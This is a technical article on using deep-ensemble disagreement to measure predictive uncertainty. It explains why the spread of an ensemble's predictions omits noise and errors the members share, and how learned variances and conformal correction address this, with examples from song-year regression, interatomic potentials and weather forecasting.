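# Deep-ensemble disagreement as a measure of predictive uncertainty, before and after conformal correction

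## Deep ensembles, their spread, and what calibration means

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. The ensemble's answer is the average of the networks' predictions. How much the predictions differ very often serves as a measure of that answer's uncertainty, and wider disagreement is taken to mean greater uncertainty.

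Ensemble disagreement is widely used to measure uncertainty. Developers who tune language models on human preferences use a "reward model" to predict how highly people would rate an output, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to quantify the uncertainty of that prediction. In robotics, Singh's *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a learned simulator of a four-legged robot in which disagreement among five predictors reduces the reward for actions whose outcomes the simulator may predict wrongly. Both uses depend on the size of the disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that the variance across a reward ensemble is useful only if it tracks real gaps in the model's knowledge.

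### Training the members

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the standard recipe. The ensemble has M members, all with the same network design. Each member starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the entire training set, presented in its own random order. The recommended default is M = 5. A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), still reports five as common practice, with diminishing returns beyond that. Five members need five times the computation and memory of a single network.

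The members of a deep ensemble differ only by chance, which is enough to make their predictions vary. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and networks that start with different weights tend to end at different settings, which can give different predictions on new inputs. Bagging, an older method, creates variety by training each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it and got worse results. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

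The recipe has another part, which many users drop. For regression (predicting a number rather than a category), each member outputs a prediction μ and also a variance σ², its estimate of how much the true outcome y scatters around μ. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the variance, so the best σ² matches the typical squared error. The simpler version trains each member on squared error alone. Each member outputs one number, and the differences between those numbers are the only measure of uncertainty.

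### The spread, with an example

Suppose that five members, given the same input, predict 10.1, 10.4, 9.8, 10.2 and 10.0. Their mean is 10.1. The spread is the standard deviation of the five predictions:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}.$$

The deviations from the mean are 0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.20. Dividing by M − 1 = 4 gives 0.05, and the square root is 0.22. Some papers divide by M instead, which gives a spread of 0.20. *RubricWorld* (2026), which trains five networks to predict the effect of edits to a grading rubric, uses M − 1, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use M. With five members, dividing by M − 1 makes the spread about 12% larger.

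The naive next step is to treat 0.22 as the standard deviation of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the true value, centred on 10.1. A Gaussian has 90% of its mass within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% interval is 10.1 ± 0.37, or roughly 9.7 to 10.5. If the true value is 11.0, the error is 0.9, about four times the spread. Under this Gaussian, an error at least that large has a probability below 1 in 10,000.

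Part of the problem is that five predictions give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the truth were a sixth draw from the same Gaussian as the predictions, the correct 90% interval (from Student's t distribution) would be 10.1 ± 0.52. That interval still misses the true value of 11.0, but the miss is less damning, because a value that far out would turn up about once in fifty tries. The calculation also assumes that the truth scatters the way the predictions do, and it is not obvious why it should, since the predictions are guesses at the answer.

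Some papers treat the spread as the standard deviation of the error. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) takes a point where the error is roughly 0.018 and the spread 0.006, and concludes that the truth lies about three standard deviations away and that the network is "99% sure" the true value is wrong. The 99% follows only if the spread is the standard deviation of the error, and an error three times the spread is at least as good a reason to doubt the spread as to accept that conclusion. Other papers are more careful. *RubricWorld* warns that its standard deviation is "not a calibrated confidence interval". It uses the standard deviation only to choose which edits to try, and chooses which to keep with a separate test on fresh data. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) gives much the same warning about its own spread.

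### Three quantities that go by similar names

The total predictive variance is a different number from the spread. It exists only when the members output variances of their own, and it adds the two kinds of variation:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the average learned variance, which estimates the noise in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty). The second is the squared spread, with M as the divisor, which represents uncertainty about the model itself (epistemic uncertainty). Gillis and Trappenberg caution that such splits are partly a convention, since the same variation can count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another.

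The example shows how much the first term matters. If each of the five members also outputs a variance of 0.64, the total is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, its square root is 0.82, and the 90% interval becomes 10.1 ± 1.36. The true value of 11.0 now lies well inside the interval, although the predictions and their spread have not changed.

Classifiers, which choose among categories, need a third quantity, because a label has no standard deviation. The simplest measure is the probability that two members give different labels, averaged over all pairs of members. If three members label an image "cat" and two label it "dog", six of the ten pairs disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead compare probabilities, summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of each member's class probabilities from the ensemble average. The two measures can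 give different results. If five members all choose "cat", with probabilities ranging from 0.55 to 0.95, the first measure is zero even though their probabilities differ considerably.

A claim about one of these quantities may not hold for another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that deep ensembles are well calibrated, but for regression that result is for the total predictive variance, and they report in their appendix that the raw spread is much too small. Similarly, a result on how often two classifiers disagree doesn't establish anything about the width of a regression interval. The quantities can also be mixed up within a single project. In the robot simulator that Singh examined, the code computes both the average learned standard deviation and the spread, but passes only the spread on to the robot's training. The accompanying paper's equation specifies a variance where the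 code uses a standard deviation, and the paper's first author intended the standard deviation. In the five-prediction example, the variance is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

We cannot tell from one input whether 0.22 is the right size, because even a perfect 90% interval misses one time in ten. Instead, we build a 90% interval for each of many inputs with known outcomes and measure the coverage, which is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. An ensemble is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes, its 50% intervals about half, and so on at every level. It is overconfident if coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if coverage is well above it.

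Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) count accurate predictions as part of calibration in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, a review of calibration measures for regression. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat accuracy and calibration as separate, which is more useful for judging whether a spread is the right size. Someone who predicts the historical average temperature every day, with the historical standard deviation as the uncertainty, can be well calibrated but quite inaccurate. A network whose typical error is 0.01 but whose stated uncertainty is 0.001 is accurate but badly overconfident.

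Calibration is also separate from ranking, or whether inputs with larger spreads tend to have larger errors. Dividing every spread by ten leaves the order of the inputs unchanged but sharply reduces coverage. Singh therefore scores ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, and scores the size of the spread with other measures. Conversely, intervals of the same width for every input can have perfect average coverage but give no information about which predictions to distrust.

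Coverage also doesn't account for the width of the intervals. As Wibbeke and colleagues point out, widening the intervals can raise coverage, so a coverage figure means little unless the width is reported too. Some scores combine the two. For a 90% interval, the interval score is the width plus twenty times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is better. In the example, the naive interval is only 0.74 wide but misses 11.0 by 0.53, so it scores about 11.4. The interval from the total variance contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 2.7. Combined scores are harder to interpret, however, and when Wibbeke and colleagues benchmarked a range of calibration measures, the measures often gave contradictory results for the same correction.

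### The measures

Two simple measures, both defined by Singh, are mostly enough to check a spread. The first is coverage at one and two standard deviations, which is the fraction of errors no larger than the spread and the fraction no larger than twice the spread. For a calibrated Gaussian, these are 68% and 95%. The second is the mean absolute error divided by the mean spread. This ratio should be about 0.80, because the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. A ratio of 1 indicates mild overconfidence rather than a perfect match. With Gaussian errors, it corresponds to a spread 20% too small and one-sigma coverage of about 58%.

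If the errors are Gaussian and the spread is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the measures move together as follows.

| Spread, relative to the true standard deviation of the error | Mean absolute error over mean spread | Coverage at ±1 spread | Coverage at ±2 spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.40 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Equal | 0.80 | 68% | 95% |
| Half as large | 1.6 | 38% | 68% |
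| A quarter as large | 3.2 | 20% | 38% |

Real errors often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning more very large misses, and then the columns no longer agree. A correction that restores coverage at one spread can leave it too low at two. A ratio of averages can also come out near 0.80 even when the spread is too small on some inputs and too large on others.

Weather forecasters, who have run ensembles for decades, use a related check that inverts the fraction. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning forecasting system, divides the spread by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. It then multiplies by √((M+1)/M), where M is the number of members, to correct for small ensembles. This factor is 1.10 for five members. The result should be about 1 if the members and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the truth with any member would leave their joint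 distribution unchanged. Values below 1 indicate overconfidence. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) warns that this reading assumes negligible systematic bias, which often goes unrecognised, and argues that a match between spread and error is not enough to show that an ensemble is reliable.

Conformal prediction corrects the size of an uncertainty score after training. It compares the score with the actual errors on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training, then sets the interval widths so that average coverage on new inputs reaches a chosen level, provided that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) call the variance across an ensemble a "heuristic" uncertainty, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees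 for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) applies the same word to any uncorrected uncertainty model. Such scores are heuristic because larger values should go with larger errors, but nothing guarantees that they have the right size.

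## What the spread measures, and the noise it omits

A short calculation shows how large the spread would need to be. Suppose the outcome for a single input is y = f + ε, where f is the best prediction that anyone could make from that input and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s². Suppose also that infinitely many networks are trained on the same data with the same recipe, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Their predictions for this input scatter around an average with variance v. That average may differ from f by a gap b. This gap is the shared error, because every network has it. For instance, a network too small for its task may miss f in the same direction whatever its starting weights.

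An ensemble is a set of M draws from this supply. Its mean misses the outcome by b, plus the average of the members' own deviations, minus the noise. The deviations and the noise are independent and average zero, so the squares simply add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar\mu-y)^2\big]=s^2+b^2+\frac{v}{M},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{spread}^2\big]=v.$$

The noise and the error shared by all members add to the ensemble's prediction error but not to the spread. The scatter v adds to both, though averaging over M members shrinks its contribution to the prediction error.

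A single member has an expected squared error of s² + b² + v, where s² is the noise variance, b² is the squared error the members share, and v is the variance between members. Averaging M members lowers this error by v(1 − 1/M), which is 80% of v for five members. The squared spread therefore estimates roughly the part of the error that averaging removes. The error that remains is mostly noise and shared error.

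### An example with numbers

Suppose an ensemble has five members, the noise has standard deviation s = 1, the shared error is b = 0.5, and the members' scatter has variance v = 0.25. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.30, so the root-mean-square error is 1.14, and the spread is about 0.5. A nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 spreads, or 0.82, to each side of the mean. If the noise and the scatter are Gaussian, this interval contains the outcome about 52% of the time. That assumes a spread of exactly 0.5. A spread estimated from five members varies by chance, which lowers coverage to just under half.

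The table changes one ingredient at a time.

| Case | s² | b² | v | M | Root-mean-square error | Spread | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 100 members | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 53% |
| No shared error | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 58% |
| No noise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 93% |
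| More scatter | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 87% |

Using twenty times as many members helps very little, because the extra members only make the estimate of v more precise, and v is the wrong quantity to estimate. Removing the shared error also helps only slightly here, because the noise is much larger. When the noise is removed, the spread is close to the size of the error, even though the networks and their predictions have not changed.

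### When the outcome behaves like one more member

In the last two rows, s² + b² equals v. The sum s² + b² is the outcome's mean squared distance from the average of all possible members, and v is a member's mean squared distance from that same average. When the two are equal, the outcome lies as far from that average as a typical member does, and in this sense it behaves like one more member. The expected squared error is then v + v/M, or v(1 + 1/M). The v/M term is there because the mean of M members differs slightly from the average of all possible members. The correction is larger for a spread computed with M as the divisor. The squared error should then be (M + 1)/(M − 1) times the squared spread, which is 1.5 times for five members.

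Nothing in ordinary training makes this equality hold. Each network minimises its own squared error, and its loss contains no term for the distance to the other networks. Since no network can reduce the noise in new outcomes, training well means making b² + v small. If anything, this pushes v down, and nothing stops it from falling below s² + b². With unlimited data and ideal training, both b and v would vanish, so the ensemble's spread would be zero while its error would still be of size s.

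Weather forecasters reached the same relation by another route. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* credits Fortin and colleagues (2014) with proving that the expected squared error is (M + 1)/M times the expected squared spread if the truth is exchangeable with the members. *GenCast* takes its correction for ensemble size from the same work. A variant in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) makes the link to the calculation above clearer by subtracting the average squared spread divided by M from the squared error before forming the ratio. In the notation used here, that leaves s² + b² to compare directly with v. The ratio should be 1 if the means, variances and covariances are exchangeable, even if the whole joint distribution is not.

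Forecasters also work to make the spread equal the error. They perturb the starting conditions of each forecast and can adjust the size of the perturbations until the two agree. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compared spread and error for the northern hemisphere in 1996, 2005 and 2014, using the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. The errors shrank over those years, and the spread came to match them better. A deep ensemble has no comparable setting, so its members differ by whatever amount their random starting weights and data order produce.

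Spread and error can agree on average but differ widely at particular inputs. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* includes a simulated 50-member ensemble whose forecasts have four times the variance of the truth. Its average spread and average error satisfy the relation exactly, but the simulation's parameters imply that the spread is 0.84 everywhere while the error varies with the ensemble mean. When the mean is near its long-run average, the root-mean-square error is only about 0.15, so the spread is more than five times too large. When the mean lies two standard deviations from that average, the error is about 1.7, so the spread is about half the size it should be.

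### Five networks and the release year of a song

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the shortfall in an appendix to the paper that introduced deep ensembles. They used the simpler version of the method, without learned variances, and trained five networks on squared error to predict a song's release year from measurements of its sound, using the Year Prediction MSD data. At each nominal level from 10% to 90%, they built a Gaussian interval for every test song and counted how many intervals contained the true year. The intervals were consistently too narrow, and the 80% intervals contained the true year for only 20% of the songs.

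If the errors are Gaussian, that figure determines the size of the spread. An 80% interval extends 1.28 spreads to each side, and the central 20% of a Gaussian lies within 0.253 standard deviations of its centre. So 1.28 spreads equal 0.253 true standard deviations, and the spread is 0.198 times the size it should be, or about a fifth. The ensemble's root-mean-square error was 8.92 years, which suggests a typical spread of around 1.8 years. The 80% intervals would then have been roughly ±2.3 years, where ±11.4 was needed.

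This conversion is rough because it assumes that the spread is wrong by the same factor for every song. Part of the gap also comes from dividing by M in the original calculation. Dividing by M − 1 would reduce the factor from five to about four and a half. Even so, disagreement between the networks corresponds to only 4% or 5% of the error in squared terms, which is how the parts of the error add up.

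The same appendix compares the methods on several other data sets, which helps check whether the calibration result on the first was due to chance. It uses the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction, this is the training loss for learned variance, up to a constant. On the Boston housing data, the five-network spread scored 17.28, while a single network that learned its own variance scored 2.55.

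| Data set | Spread of 5 networks | Spread of 10 networks | One network with learned variance | Five networks with learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
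| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The gap comes entirely from the stated uncertainty, not from poor predictions. On Boston housing, the five networks trained on squared error were slightly more accurate than the single network, with a root-mean-square error of 3.09 against 3.17. Ensembling cannot explain the single network's better score either, because that network was used alone.

Most or all of the improvement from five to ten networks could come from fewer accidental near-agreements between predictions, with the typical spread still far too small. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a larger ensemble would eventually get the size of the spread right. The score's penalty for errors divides the squared error by the squared spread, and this ratio becomes enormous when five predictions fall close together by chance, as they sometimes do. For Gaussian members with the same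 v throughout, using ten members instead of five would reduce the average penalty by a factor of 1.75 through steadier estimates of v alone. The scores for Boston housing, power plant and protein fell by a similar factor, about 1.6.

The spread does as well as the learned variance only on the naval propulsion data. These data come from a numerical simulator, so they contain very little noise, and the identity implies that the spread should do best when noise is low. But low noise does not guarantee this result. The energy data also come from simulated buildings, and there the spread did worse than the learned variance, scoring 9.54 against 1.61. Low noise removes one source of error, but it leaves the error the members share and the chance variation that comes from using only five members.

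### Adding a learned variance

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the learned variance as a remedy. It matches the typical squared error of a network's own prediction, so it includes the noise that the spread omits. On the song data, intervals built from the total predictive variance had close to nominal coverage at every level.

In the running example, suppose that each of the five members learns the true noise variance, 1. The squared spread, computed with M as the divisor, averages 0.20, so the total variance is 1.20 and the 90% interval extends 1.80 to each side. Its coverage is 89%, up from 52%. The spread is still about 0.5, less than half the error. Coverage improves because the interval now uses the total variance, most of which is the learned noise variance. Anyone who trains the networks in the recommended way but passes on only their disagreement, as the code of the robot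 simulator in Singh's study does, gets none of this benefit.

The table above also supports this. Replacing the spread with one network's learned variance lowered the Boston housing score by almost 15, and using five such networks instead of one lowered it by a further 0.14. In regression, the good calibration that deep ensembles are known for comes largely from their learned variances. The extra networks are still worth training for other reasons. In a toy problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks helped most far from the training data, where a single network has no data from which to learn the variance.

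*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) also found that ensemble spread and learned variance measure different things. It covered ten data sets with 50 random splits each, and included five-member deep ensembles as well as ensembles made by randomly switching off parts of one network. On two very skewed data sets, the methods with learned variance produced far too wide intervals. Leaving the learned variance out of the total fixed the width, but the intervals then lost their approximately correct coverage and behaved like those of an ordinary ensemble without learned variance.

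The learned variance can include a network's own error as well as noise, because a network that predicts badly at some input can lower its loss by predicting a larger variance there, whatever the cause. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a deep ensemble on synthetic data. In one part of the input range, the true function oscillates and is hard to learn, while the noise is close to zero. The networks had not recovered the function there, yet their spread was small. Their learned variance was large because it had absorbed the systematic error. A reader who took the learned variance to measure only noise, and the spread to measure all other uncertainty, would wrongly conclude that the outcomes were noisy and that model uncertainty was low.

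This mislabelling partly helps the total variance, because b² is part of the error and the spread omits it. If the members in the running example learned a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, coverage would be 92% instead of 89%. The total would then be adequate, even though neither of its parts measures what its name suggests. However, this works only if errors on the training data resemble errors on new inputs. A network that overfits makes small errors on its training examples, so it learns a variance that is too small for new inputs.

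### The spread as model uncertainty alone

One reasonable reply is that the spread was only meant to show model uncertainty. Dewolf, for one, describes the ensemble variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and "not so much the aleatoric uncertainty". On this view, 20% coverage is not a failure of the spread, because coverage also depends on aleatoric uncertainty, which the spread was not meant to measure.

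The reply is right that noise doesn't belong in model uncertainty, and leaving it out is sometimes an advantage. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that high epistemic uncertainty marks the regions where more training data would probably improve the model. Including noise would make those regions harder to identify. But if the spread isn't meant to cover outcomes, then coverage of outcomes, the usual test, can't show that it has the right size. Anyone who defends the spread this way needs to propose another test.

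An interval based on the spread of the five members, suitably widened for the small sample, would contain the prediction of a sixth at about the stated rate. This is true almost by construction, since the same random training procedure would produce all six networks. It holds however large b is, so it shows how repeatable the training is, not whether the predictions are correct. Jiménez and colleagues call this variation between networks procedural uncertainty. They distinguish it from data uncertainty, the variation that would appear if the training set had come out differently. An ensemble trained on one fixed data set does not represent data uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* lists similar contributions to uncertainty (limited data, misspecified models and noisy optimisation) and cautions that an estimate may account for only some of them.

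A more useful target is f, the best prediction. The spread would be calibrated as model uncertainty if 90% intervals built from it contained f at about 90% of inputs, and likewise at other levels. The noise drops out of the identity, leaving an expected squared error against f of b² + v/M. For this to have the right size, b² must equal v on average, meaning that the shared error must typically be as large as the scatter between members.

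The running example happens to meet this condition, with b = 0.5 and v = 0.25. Its root-mean-square error against f is 0.55, which equals the spread of 0.5 after the correction for five members. The spread is therefore the right size for uncertainty about the best prediction, but it covers only half of the actual outcomes. Which of these matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone deciding where to collect data may care about f, while someone who needs to know how hot tomorrow will be also has to account for the noise.

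Training on squared error doesn't ensure that real ensembles meet this condition either, because it reduces both b² and v without making them equal. If the shared error is much larger than the scatter, the spread underestimates even model uncertainty. If the shared error is close to zero, the spread is too large, because the mean of five members is then more accurate than any of them.

Finding out which is the case requires knowing f, which is usually unknown outside simulations. Particle physics offers a good setting. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) train networks to imitate calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine how often particles collide in a given way. The calculations are slow but deterministic, so a label can be free of noise. They divide the difference between the ensemble's prediction and the true amplitude by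 the spread, and call the result the statistical pull. They expect the pull to follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1 if the networks have no systematic bias.

The mean square of the pull is roughly (b² + v/M)/v, where b is the error the members share, v is the variance of their scatter, and M is the number of members. If b were zero at every input, five independent members would give a pull with a standard deviation of about 0.45, because averaging makes the prediction's typical error smaller than the spread. A value near 1 requires a shared error of about the same size as the scatter, with a sign that varies between inputs. Comparing the pull with a unit Gaussian is therefore a sensible check on whether the spread is the right size for model uncertainty, but a match isn't evidence that the members have no errors in common.

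When labels are noisy, a second-best method is to estimate the noise separately and subtract it. Weather forecasters routinely subtract the variance of their measurement error from the squared error before comparing the result with the spread. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, this requires unbiased observations whose errors are independent of the forecasts and the true state, and a correct value for the measurement variance. Repeated measurements at the same input can supply that value. The ensemble's own learned variance is not a reliable substitute, because it may already contain the shared error that the test is meant to detect.

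Subtraction works poorly when noise makes up most of the error. In the song data, the squared error is about 80 and the squared spread is between 3 and 4. If the unpredictable part of the release year has a standard deviation of 8.7 years, the spread is about the right size as a measure of model uncertainty, but if the standard deviation is 8.0 years, the spread is only about half the size it should be. All the methods that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues list for these data have errors between 8.85 and 9.02 years, which is consistent with a noise level near 8.7. But these methods all use similar small networks, which could equally well share the same mistakes. The experiment shows that the spread is far too small as an estimate of the error in a song's predicted year, but it doesn't show whether the spread was a fair measure of what the networks didn't know.

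## Errors that all members share

Noise in the song data hid the size of the shared error b. Networks trained by the same procedure can make the same mistakes for many reasons, some of which persist regardless of the number of networks or examples.

### Why members make the same mistakes

Every member learns from the same labels, so a systematic error in the labels ends up in every member. Machine-learned interatomic potentials, for example, predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from the atoms' positions. Their labels usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, point out that the approximations in such calculations are often the main source of disagreement with experiment. Five networks that reproduced DFT perfectly would agree with one another but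 share its errors about the real material.

Gaps in the training data have a similar effect. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, fitted two potentials to a standard silicon data set in which every example of a crystal defect is a snapshot from a hot simulation. He then tested them on defects whose atoms had settled into their lowest-energy positions. Both potentials underestimated the formation energy of all four defects, the smaller one by 0.9 to 1.7 eV and the larger one by 0.1 to 0.6 eV, and the uncertainty intervals failed on these defects. The intervals came from a jackknife, which measures how far the fit moves when one training configuration is left out. Leaving out one hot snapshot changes little because the remaining snapshots have the same bias.

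Members also receive the same inputs and can learn to ignore the same part of them. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks on the same fixed image features to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while the disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. The networks received the pusher's velocity as explicit numbers and had learned to ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction shows up. That information was in the images, so the resulting error counts as b. A sudden shove that no image had yet recorded multiplied the error by 11.2 and left the disagreement unchanged, but this error is noise for these networks because even the best possible prediction from the input would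 miss the shove.

The architecture can make an error unavoidable for every member. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, without noise, and each member can only fit a straight line. With plenty of data, the line with the smallest average squared error is flat, at a height of 1/3. Every member that trains fully on the same data reaches the same line, whatever its starting weights, so the spread is zero even though the root-mean-square error is 0.30. Training each member on its own resample barely helps. With 100 training points, the predictions at x = 0 would scatter by about 0.03 around a value that is 0.33 too high. With 10,000 points, the scatter would shrink to about 0.003, but the predictions would still be about 0.33 too high.

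Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper, warns of the same problem in ensembles whose networks lack the capacity to represent the best function.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that ensemble members still share errors when the networks are large enough to represent almost any function. They split the shared error into approximation error, which comes from what the model cannot represent, and estimation bias, which comes from finite data and from regularisation (techniques that discourage overly complicated fits). A flexible network can have negligible approximation error and still have substantial estimation bias. All members minimise the same loss with the same regularisation, so they tend to smooth over the same difficult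 regions.

Ensemble members often also share pretrained weights, because developers fine-tune several copies of one network that has already learned from a large general data set. The copies start from nearly the same weights, which removes most of the variety that random starting weights are supposed to provide.

### More members do not reveal it

A larger ensemble gives a steadier estimate of the scatter v, but no information about b.

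Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the members' outputs alone can recover the error they share. They study a panel of judge models that score a language model's answers. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores. If five judges each give an answer about 7 points, it may deserve 7, or it may deserve 4 and all five are 3 points too generous. Deciding between these requires a label, some other outside check, or an extra assumption.

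A correlation between the members' errors makes the cost easier to see. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab's formula gives an effective number of members of

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

The effective ensemble size is the number of members with uncorrelated errors whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. If the labels contain no noise, the assumptions used to calculate this size also determine the ratio of the ensemble's root-mean-square error to its spread.

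| Correlation between members' errors | Effective members, M = 5 | Effective members, M = 30 | Error over spread, M = 5 | Error over spread, M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.85, an ensemble of thirty is barely more accurate than a single member. The spread of the predictions is less than half the size of the ensemble's error, whether there are five members or thirty. A constant offset, such as every member predicting 3 points too high everywhere, widens this gap because it adds to the error without changing the spread, and it doesn't show up in the correlation.

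Labels can reveal the shared error, but noise in the labels looks just like it. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two labels for each input, with independent errors. They multiply the ensemble's error against one label by its error against the other, then average the products. The noise cancels, leaving b² + v/M in the notation used here. This would not have helped in the earlier experiment, because a song has only one release year.

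### Potentials with nearly noise-free labels

Repeating a well-converged density functional theory (DFT) calculation gives the same answer, so the DFT labels used to train interatomic potentials have almost no noise. Noise therefore can't explain a large gap between an ensemble's spread and its error relative to DFT.

In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) trained ensembles in four case studies and compared the ensembles' uncertainties with their errors on data from outside the training distribution. They found that the ensembles were often overconfident and concluded that each system and architecture needs its own calibration.

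Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) measured the shared part of the error directly in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*. They trained 30 equivariant networks, which are built so that rotating the atoms rotates the predicted forces with them, on simulations of liquid silicon at 2,000 K and five densities. Only the random starting weights differed between networks. On 1,000 unseen liquid configurations, the average correlation between two networks' errors was 0.85. By the table above, the typical error should then be about 2.4 times the spread. Lu and colleagues found many of the liquid errors reasonably close to the spread, but most errors exceeded it where the spread was below 1 meV per atom.

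The gap was wider for solid silicon. Across eight crystal structures, almost every error was larger than the spread, by up to a factor of about five. The predicted energy of the most stable crystal was 0.115 eV per atom too high, and the ensemble predicted the wrong structure to be the most stable. The formation energies for a missing atom and an extra atom in the crystal were wrong by around 1 eV, and the DFT value never fell within one spread of the prediction. The solids differ from the liquid training data, so these results mix shared error with the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The correlation of 0.85 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the same kind of liquid as the training data.

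The spread grew with the number of networks and levelled off at around 30, where it was 2 to 2.5 times its value for four. If the members' predictions were Gaussian, small-sample effects would explain a rise of only about 20%. A few networks may have made predictions far from the rest, and small ensembles would usually have missed them. In that case, the extra networks improved the estimate of v, but the spread was still too small.

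Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, explain why ordinary training conceals misspecification. If a distribution over the model's parameters is chosen to minimize average squared error, the best one puts all its weight on the single best setting, because an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The stated uncertainty is then zero, however badly that setting fits. As the amount of data grows, Bayesian inference, the standard way to derive such a distribution, converges to the same setting. Deep ensembles keep some spread because a network's loss has many separate low points, but Perez and colleagues note that this spread isn't guaranteed to bound the error.

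Their alternative method finds, for each training value, the parameter setting that matches it exactly while worsening the overall fit as little as possible. These settings would be identical if one setting could match every value, but they differ when the model is misspecified. The method then draws new models at random from the smallest box in parameter space that contains all the settings.

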